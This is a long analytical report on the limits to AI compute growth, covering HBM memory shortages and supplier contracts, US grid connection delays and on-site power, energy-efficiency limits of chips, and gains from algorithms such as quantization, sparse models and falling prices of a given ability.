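This shortage differs from earlier ones in the product, the contracts and the number of suppliers. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 89% of 12-layer stacks work. If the chance is 97%, only 69% work. A new production line with slightly worse quality therefore loses far more of its output than it would making single chips. Samsung and SK Hynix both blame increasingly complex manufacturing for the slow growth in capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

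HBM is also less interchangeable than ordinary memory. Customers test each supplier's stacks for a particular AI chip and can't easily switch suppliers. TechInsights thinks this has made the memory market less cyclical, though still fundamentally cyclical.

However, the price of ordinary DRAM now gives makers a reason to move some wafers back from HBM, or to charge much more for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest kind, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. DDR5 already costs $3.25 per gigabit, at $52 for 16 gigabits, and a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM. On these figures, a wafer of ordinary DRAM earns roughly two to three times as much as a wafer of HBM. Moving wafers back would help phone and PC makers but leave less HBM for AI chips. Charging more for HBM would raise the cost of AI computing just as ordinary memory became easier to buy.

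Long contracts could make a crash less likely. Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, and SK Hynix has already sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity this way. A maker with guaranteed orders can plan a factory without guessing future prices, and customers have less reason to place duplicate orders.

Contracts have failed in a crash before, though. Makers of solar panels signed long contracts for purified silicon in 2008, when it cost over $400 a kilogram. By 2012 the price had fallen below $30, and many of the makers renegotiated or refused to pay. The American supplier Hemlock won a judgment of nearly $800 million against a German customer in 2016, but the customer's parent company filed for insolvency the next year. A contract with an AI company likewise protects a supplier only if that company can pay.

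Finally, the suppliers may choose not to build too much. Three companies make over 90% of the world's DRAM, and all of them went through the glut of 2023. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that makers were restricting shipments in October. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. The makers' total output is unlikely to fall that far, since shipments were growing slightly in the third quarter. The sources probably mean supply to smaller customers, such as the companies that assemble memory modules for PCs.

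Three companies can restrain supply more easily than 20 can, but doing so leaves an opening for newcomers. Japanese restraint in 1987 helped Samsung establish itself, and high prices are now helping Chinese makers do the same. The trade body SEMI lists a talk by the memory analyst Mike Howard on whether scarcity could become the industry's normal state. Neither the physics of memory nor the supply of land would make scarcity normal, and even a shortage until 2030 would not be a lasting limit.

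### The fall in chip shares

Shares in memory makers stopped rising in July 2026, when investors began to consider that spending on AI could lead to an oversupply of DRAM. Heavier losses came in October and November, when the PHLX index of chip companies fell by a quarter, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. In *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?*, on the same site, Ehsan (2026) describes SanDisk and Micron shares sliding at the start of December. The price of a type of flash chip used in memory cards had just fallen for the first time in almost two years, after rising 14-fold.

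These losses suggest that investors doubt future profits. They don't show that anyone has too many chips, because DRAM revenue and contract prices were setting records as the shares fell. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Memory costs 4.5 times as much as a year ago, so a return to normal prices would cut those profits sharply, even if AI companies kept buying more memory every year.

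Reuters reported in November that investors were also worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. If permits or politics slowed construction, demand for chips would fall even though AI companies still wanted more computing power.

The sell-off could also end the shortage sooner, because AI companies that depend on new investment may have to order less. But memory makers may become more reluctant to build factories, and then there would be too few to meet the next rise in demand, as happened after 2023.

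### What an AI glut would leave behind

The fibre boom left ducts that were still useful after 20 years. AI companies spend a larger share of their money on equipment that ages quickly. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The lifetimes below are typical figures from engineering and accounting.

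| Asset | Typical useful life |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 4–6 years |
| Cooling and backup power | 15–20 years |
| Data centre building | 25–40 years |
| Grid connection and substation | 40 years or more |
| Cable duct | 50 years or more |

Suppose a site costs $55 billion, with $35 billion for chips that last five years and $20 billion for everything else, which lasts 25. After five years, the chips have no book value and the rest has a book value of $16 billion, about 29% of the original investment. The proportion would be much higher for a fibre cable, because most of the cost is digging the trench.

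Companies disagree about how long chips last. In 2025 Meta extended the period over which it writes off most servers to five and a half years. Amazon shortened its period from six years to five for some equipment because AI technology was changing faster. Some chips fail earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published by Meta in 2024, records 220 interruptions from faulty graphics chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail within a year if every interruption permanently disabled a chip, but engineers can often restart or repair them.

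An old chip is worth running as long as its rent covers its operating cost. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and the rest of the site uses roughly as much again for each chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 11 cents an hour, while an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. In a glut, owners would lose money on their investment but keep renting out old chips at very low prices, since even 30 cents an hour would more than cover the electricity. Universities and small companies could then get a few years of cheap computing.

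How long chips stay in use depends partly on the power supply. If electricity is scarce, an owner with a fixed amount of power earns more by replacing old chips with new ones that do several times as much work per watt, so the old ones may be scrapped while they still work.

The buildings would last longer than the chips but might need expensive changes. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can draw over 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while many older data centres are air-cooled and were designed for 10 or 20 kilowatts per rack. Memory factories are easier to reuse, because a clean room can house several generations of machines, and a plant built for AI memory can later make chips for phones. The grid connection may be the most valuable part of an abandoned data centre, since the next owner could install new chips without waiting years for power.

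## Is electricity a harder limit than chips?

In the United States, electricity can take longer to arrange than chips. A large data centre takes about two years to build, while its grid connection can take seven. But electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of AI computing than chips are, so companies can afford expensive alternatives to waiting for a connection, such as running their own gas turbines. Spending more doesn't always get them the permits and local consent that power lines and data centres need, a problem that also slowed broadband. Physics limits how much computation a unit of electricity can power, but today's chips are still far from that limit.

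### How much power AI needs

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. That is an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 108 in 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

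The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. But a request to an AI agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and more people use AI every year. The IEA therefore expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

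Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gets a much higher figure than the IEA by extending the recent trend of power requirements doubling every year. If that continues, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 for all of US industry in 2025. The IEA's forecast is lower mainly because the IEA assumes that shortages of equipment and grid connections will slow construction.

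The largest training runs concentrate this demand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts. Developers could divide a run among several sites, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a study of how a dozen sites, spread over thousands of kilometres, could share a 10-gigawatt run. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

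Electricity has not become cheaper the way electronics have. After inflation, the average US price has stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000, by Ostrovsky's figures. A chip factory can fit more transistors on the same wafer, but a power line that carries twice the current at the same voltage needs roughly twice the metal. Power lines also need land and construction workers. In one typical Texas utility area, regulated costs such as power lines rose from 28% of the average household's bill in 2002 to 40% in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

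Some parts of the power system have become much cheaper, as electronics have. The price of batteries fell 98.8% between 1990 and 2024, or about 12% a year. Cheap batteries and solar panels can lower the cost of supplying electricity, but most data centres still need a grid connection.

### From a plan to a running site

A developer who wants grid power first applies to the grid operator. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site attached and look for equipment that would overload. They quote a price for the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. If the developer continues, the engineers design the physical connection and quote a price again. The two sides sign an agreement and start work on the upgrades only after this second quote.

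Most US grid operators handle applications to connect in order of arrival and charge little for a place in the queue. Developers therefore apply before they have customers, or in several places for the same project. According to Works in Progress, developers have withdrawn 72% of the applications they made since 2000. A withdrawal can force engineers to redo their studies for the projects behind it. One wind farm's upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

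New power plants also have to queue. Their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, which delays the plants that would supply new data centres.

The site also needs transformers to change the electricity's voltage. The average wait for these is two to three years, according to the IEA's full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives four to five years, perhaps because its figure is for larger units. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for a power supply is growing and can now reach seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

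| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, many countries | As long as 5–10 years | Spencer and Singh |
| Grid connection, Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Spencer and Singh |
| Transformers | 2–3 years, or 4–5 | Spencer and Singh; NYU Development Research Institute |
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | About 2 years | Epoch AI |

These waits overlap, so the last one to end sets the opening date. Suppose a developer applies in 2026 for a power connection that takes five years, and starts building at once. The building is ready in 2028 but has no power until 2031. If the developer fills it in 2028 with chips that stay useful for five years, the chips sit idle for three of those years.

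Estimates of the resulting delays vary. The IEA calculated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. According to the NYU Development Research Institute, nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026 already faces delay or cancellation. The NYU figure includes cancellations and covers a country where the queues are unusually long.

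The queues for grid connections exaggerate demand, much as duplicate orders did for chips. In October 2025, requests to connect data centres in Texas totalled 143.5 gigawatts, although the state's main grid had never supplied more than about 86 to all its customers. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, an engineers' institution. Most of these sites will probably never be built, but each application still takes up engineers' time.

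### Power plants beside the data centre

xAI avoided the wait in Memphis by bringing its own generators. When its first Colossus data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt) from the grid. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site and planned to keep them as a backup once the grid connection was ready. Ostrovsky reports that it brought 140 megawatts of data centre into operation in 122 days.

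*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6. Spencer and Singh expect on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

A data centre with its own power plant has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, by one estimate, because turbines break down and need maintenance, and there is no grid to fill the gap. The load is also unusually unsteady because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Demand can swing by more than half the site's capacity within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

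On-site gas power also faces delays. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and a new one could take about five years to arrive, as long as many grid connections take. Turbine and transformer makers are expanding existing factories but building few new ones.

Technology companies are also backing small nuclear reactors. Their conditional agreements to buy power from these reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts a year later. But the first reactors will not open until around 2030, so they can't relieve the present shortage.

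### Does the United States have enough power?

Ostrovsky thinks US electricity supply will probably keep up, mainly because energy costs little compared with chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $700 million a year, while renting a gigawatt of AI computing cost $10 to $13 billion a year in March 2026. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 5 to 7%.

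Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, costs five to ten times as much to build as a nuclear plant of the same power. Building a new nuclear plant for every data centre would therefore add 10 to 20% to a company's construction costs.

The required growth also has a precedent. The United States uses roughly 480 gigawatts on average. Adding 80 gigawatts for AI by the end of 2030 would require growth of 3 to 4% a year, before counting other new uses. From the 1950s to the 1970s, as households bought refrigerators and air conditioners, electricity use grew by 5% a year or more. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, concludes that the country could build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants it needs, and that the main obstacles are institutions and regulation.

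SemiAnalysis disagrees about the next few years. It adds up the generating capacity that grids can count on, then subtracts peak demand and the reserve they must keep for emergencies. By this measure, US spare capacity is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027. In 2025, PJM, the largest US grid, failed to buy enough future capacity to cover its projected demand.

The disagreement is partly about what data centres do in the few hours a year when everyone else needs power too. SemiAnalysis measures spare capacity at peak demand, but most of the time a grid has plenty to spare. In 2024, 42% of the main Texas grid's capacity was unused half the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the United States could meet another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at the right times.

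That is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year, or using a quarter less power for 88 hours. According to S&P Global, an Nvidia system has cut a data centre's power use by 25% during grid emergencies without interrupting critical work. At the rents above, 0.25% of a gigawatt's yearly output is worth $25 to $33 million. Opening the site a year late costs $10 billion or more, so flexibility would be much cheaper than delay even if it cost ten times the value of the lost output.

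Grid rules don't yet reward data centers for agreeing to cut their power use when supply is short. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that engineers size a connection as if all the equipment draws full power at once, so a site that promises to cut back gains little. Electricity markets can pay power plants to produce less during a surplus, but they have no comparable scheme for paying large consumers to use less during a shortage. Texas lets new power plants connect before grid upgrades are complete if they agree to be switched off at busy times, and its connection queue moves faster than any other in the country. Data center operators would also have to solve technical problems, since stopping part of a training run can hold up the rest.

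The contrast with China supports the view that the obstacles are mostly institutional. After touring Chinese AI sites in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). One visitor's impression is limited evidence, but China had been building power plants quickly while American demand was flat. China now has power to spare but too few advanced chips, the opposite shortage from the United States.

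Even if every American site had power, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit growth through 2027. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh say current memory production is enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year, which roughly matches the growth in the IEA's central forecast. Power is therefore not yet clearly the harder limit worldwide, though it is the harder limit for a company that has secured its chips and wants to run them in Virginia.

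### When the neighbours say no

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

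Opposition had already stopped projects without a vote. In the second quarter of 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to figures cited by Spencer and Singh.

The November results don't reflect national opinion, because ballot measures usually come up where opponents have already organised. Developers can still apply in thousands of American towns despite the forty-one votes. But few places have both cheap land and a strong grid connection, and a company that loses one of them may have to start over in another grid queue.

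Opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower retail prices. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but where capacity is tight, new demand pushes prices up. In the states served by PJM, wholesale prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and the grid's independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

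Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in neighbourhoods near xAI's Memphis turbines. The gas can aggravate lung disease. Such turbines are the quickest way to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but their pollution gives neighbours a better reason to object to the next project.

Local consent has features of both a shortage and a durable limit. Money wins it less reliably than it buys chips, since offering a town twice the tax revenue may not change the vote. Developers can improve their chances by paying for grid upgrades, and governments can change their minds. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 megawatts. But consent can't be increased by building more factories, as chip supply can, and each large project that angers its neighbours may make communities elsewhere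 less willing to agree.

### How much computation a joule can buy

More efficient chips would let a site do more computation with the power it has. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak and draws 700 watts, which is about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. According to Epoch AI, chips use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses. Eliminating all of that other power use would multiply the site's computation per joule by at most 2.5, so larger gains have to come from the chips.

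In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum energy for some of the steps in a computation. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it leaves only one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the lost disorder to reappear elsewhere as heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed the limit in an experiment with a microscopic glass bead held by a laser.

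Ordinary logic circuits constantly erase bits. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, which isn't enough to recover both inputs. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes very roughly 1,000 such erasures, which require at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. An H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for the same two operations, about 240,000 times as much. The true ratio could be several times higher or lower, because the number of erasures depends on the circuit's design.

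Conventional chips can't close most of that gap. When a signal carries barely more energy than the random motion of heat, heat often flips it, just as it flips small magnetic grains on a disk. Chips also use energy to charge their wires, and designers haven't been able to lower the voltage much since Dennard scaling ended. In principle, reversible circuits, which never discard information, could use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they would have to run slowly, and none competes with ordinary AI chips.

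Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a more practical limit in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They added up the least energy that conventional circuits must use to switch transistors and charge wires, and the least they must lose to leakage. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

AI hardware has been getting about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 200-fold gain from 2023 would take 16 years, so hardware would reach the limit around 2039. If the trend has held since 2023, about a 70-fold gain remains. The date depends heavily on the 200-fold estimate, which is uncertain. If the limit is a 20-fold gain, hardware would reach it around 2032. Until then, replacing chips after five years would let an owner do about five times as much calculation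 with the same power supply.

The US Department of Energy has set a more ambitious target of a 1,000-fold gain in the two decades from 2022. If the 200-fold estimate is right, conventional circuits alone can't reach that target. Engineers would also need new kinds of device or designs that move less data.

AI chips use much of their energy to move data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few. If a fetch takes 2,000 picojoules and an operation takes 4, the chip has to use each number 500 times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch. These figures come from an older generation of chips, and memory stacked beside the processor uses less energy per bit, but the gap is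 still large. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, it uses each fetched number only once per token, so more efficient arithmetic would save very little electricity.

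## Can better algorithms and designs replace missing hardware?

Better algorithms and designs can replace much of the hardware a given task would otherwise need. The price of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks has been falling several-fold a year, much faster than chips improve. But AI companies have used the savings to run harder tasks for more people, so they still want more chips than they can get. Some of the savings seem to depend on a growing supply of compute.

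### Training with less computation

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and developers reward good results. A new training method is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with fewer operations:

efficiency gain = operations the old method needs / operations the new method needs

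Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the collections covered the whole web, and some used a classifier to pick out the most useful pages.

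The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The gain in the largest models is probably different. The biggest runs in the experiment took 10¹⁹ operations, or a few hours on one H100, while GPT-4 took an estimated 10²⁵. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. They think better recipes matter more for these models, mainly by keeping very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such improvements let a company use more hardware, so they help little if it can't get more.

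### Smaller models and shorter numbers

Running a trained model (inference) takes roughly two operations per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. A company can therefore save compute on inference by training a smaller model for longer.

Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. The smaller model correctly answers about 67% of the questions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 44% for GPT-3. Patel and Singh estimate that training the smaller model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as training GPT-3. But it uses about 330 billion fewer operations than GPT-3 to process each token, so it makes up for the extra training after 1.2 trillion tokens. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month by May 2025. Such volumes explain why, according to Patel and Han, leading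 developers train their models up to 100 times longer than would be best if training were the only cost.

Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model takes less hardware to run, but someone first needs the hardware to train the large one.

Using smaller or cheaper models can reduce the memory needed to run AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips from 2025 to 2027 could support 30 to 60 million simultaneous agents running Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two models differ in ability, so the saving applies only to work that DeepSeek V4 Pro does well enough.

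Storing a model's parameters at lower precision reduces the memory it needs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes, and the chip reads only a quarter as much data for each token. Patel and Singh describe a method called GPTQ that compresses a trained 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits per parameter in a few hours of chip time, with little loss of accuracy.

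The numbers that pass between a model's layers are harder to shorten. In models above about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these numbers are around 100 times as large as the rest. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so on a scale wide enough for the largest numbers, the ordinary ones all round to zero or one step either side of it. Engineers solve this by keeping the channels that contain the extreme values at 16 bits, or by rescaling those channels before rounding.

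The savings from lowering precision will run out. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts memory fourfold, and going all the way to a single bit would cut it only fourfold again.

### Sparse models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each token, so a dense model of the same size would do 3.6 times as much arithmetic.

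A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but it still has to keep all its experts in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token. At 16 bits, Mixtral takes up 93 gigabytes, while a dense model with 12.9 billion parameters, the number Mixtral uses for each token, would take up 26. This tradeoff is awkward while memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, but it becomes more attractive when thousands of users share one copy of the model.

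Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models were the best value among downloadable models at moderate and high levels of ability, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest levels. No dense model in their sample had an error rate much below 40% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sparse models also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better data and training.

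Other designs save memory. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the design of Llama 2 7B would need 69 gigabytes for this cache, five times as much as the model itself. Llama 3 8B would need 17 gigabytes, because groups of its attention units share stored results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compressed the stored results, which cuts the cache about tenfold compared with the older design.

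### Faster matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found method that multiplies very large matrices in far fewer steps than the standard method. The standard method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The new one takes about n^2.25, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

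For matrices with 10,000 rows, a typical size in large language models, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, a thousandfold difference. The actual saving also depends on a constant factor that the exponent leaves out. If the new method takes c × n^2.25 steps, it takes fewer steps than the standard one only when c is smaller than n^0.75, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rows. If c were a million, the new method would take fewer steps only above 100 million rows.

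Earlier results give little reason to expect a small constant. The methods behind the previous record exponent, about 2.37, have constants so large that nobody runs them. Volker Strassen's 1969 method has a small constant and an exponent of 2.81, but AI software hardly uses it because it moves more data, loses some accuracy and doesn't suit circuits built for the standard method.

A faster matrix multiplication method also wouldn't help when a model generates text for a single user. The chip multiplies each n × n matrix by one column of numbers, which takes about n² steps whatever the method, and it spends most of its time fetching the matrix from memory. The 2026 results changed a theoretical bound, but there is no good reason yet to lower estimates of what AI costs to run.

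### Chips for one task

A chip reads a user's whole prompt at once, so it can use each parameter many times after fetching it. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time. Whether arithmetic or memory then limits the chip depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it reads. Patel and Singh compare this with a critical value:

critical operations per byte = peak operations per second / bytes read per second

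An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, or roughly 600 operations per byte. Generating text for one user at 8-bit precision takes only 2 operations per byte, so the arithmetic circuits run at about 0.3% of their peak speed. In principle, serving 300 users together would keep the circuits busy, because the chip can read the parameters once for everyone. In practice, it must also read each user's key-value cache separately.

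A designer who cares only about this work can therefore leave out some arithmetic units and add faster memory. The American company Groq put all of its first chip's memory on the processor itself, so the chip needs neither scarce high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. But each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 300 of these ordinary logic dies, compared with one or two H100s.

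According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore became 1.8 times as useful for agents, which suggests that new chips are better balanced for this work. Much of the gain probably came from faster memory. But high-bandwidth memory is the input that is hardest to get, so chips that use more of it only partly get around the shortage.

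Specialised chips are also risky because their designers must predict which models people will use. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *AI+HW 2035* that AI changes over months, while hardware takes years to change. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are better for large, stable workloads, and that graphics chips remain the flexible default, with about 80% of the market by revenue.

Chen and colleagues want researchers to make AI 1,000 times as efficient in ten years by designing models and hardware together. They propose stacking memory and logic in the same chip so that moving data uses less energy. A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling efficiency about every year. Algorithms alone have recently improved faster than that, though no one knows whether their recent pace can last a decade.

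### The falling price of a given ability

Several groups have measured what all these substitutes add up to. Gundlach and colleagues collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They kept only the best-value models, those that no earlier model beat on both score and price, and fitted

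log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit spreads out scores near 0 and 100%, where a small improvement means more. The number c measures how fast the price falls at a constant score. On science and mathematics questions, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The average for software engineering was similar, but it was based on only 21 prices. When the researchers included models that were not the best value, prices fell almost half as fast.

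Price declines vary widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Buyers of simple AI services have therefore gained much less than they would have at the average rate.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used only models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps profits on these low. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which includes gains from better data, distillation and sparse designs. On this estimate, a company with no new chips could do about three times as much work on a fixed task each year as it did the year before.

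Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds a faster fall by tracking the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price dropped 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an example from this work in which the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in mid-2026. That drop of about 725-fold is unusually steep, since a rate of 13-fold a year would give only a 47-fold drop in 18 months.

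Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much more modest result from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The posted price of the same model fell about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, the price per token halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
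|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The part due to algorithms | 3-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token of the same model | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | None |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because researchers measured prices for different kinds of buyers. A buyer who switches to the best-value model every few months sees roughly the figures in the upper rows. One who stays with the same model, or always wants the newest reasoning model, sees roughly those in the lower rows.

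Benchmarks add further doubt because their questions sometimes leak into training data and make a cheap model look better than it is. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with suspected leaks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend shifted by a factor of 1.6 a year. The direction shown by all these measurements is more reliable than any single rate.

### Faster progress in pretraining

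On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which is how badly they predict text they haven't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

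In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 of these models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The standard scaling laws imply a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

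Loss falls both when a company uses better methods and when it trains a larger model on more chips, so nobody can work out the gain in efficiency without knowing how much compute each model took.

The sharp bend may also have an ordinary cause. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once on hardware it had not fully used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If this is right, part of the recent pace comes from catching up and won't last.

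Two technical doubts remain about the drop, though neither seems likely to explain all of it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter a loss averaged per token, and the sample of code was small. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls, but Kaplan warns that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, so a loss curve would not have shown it.

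### Does efficiency research need compute?

If researchers need ever more chips to find better algorithms, a hardware shortage will also slow algorithmic progress. The forecast that slower growth in compute would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033 depends on this assumption.

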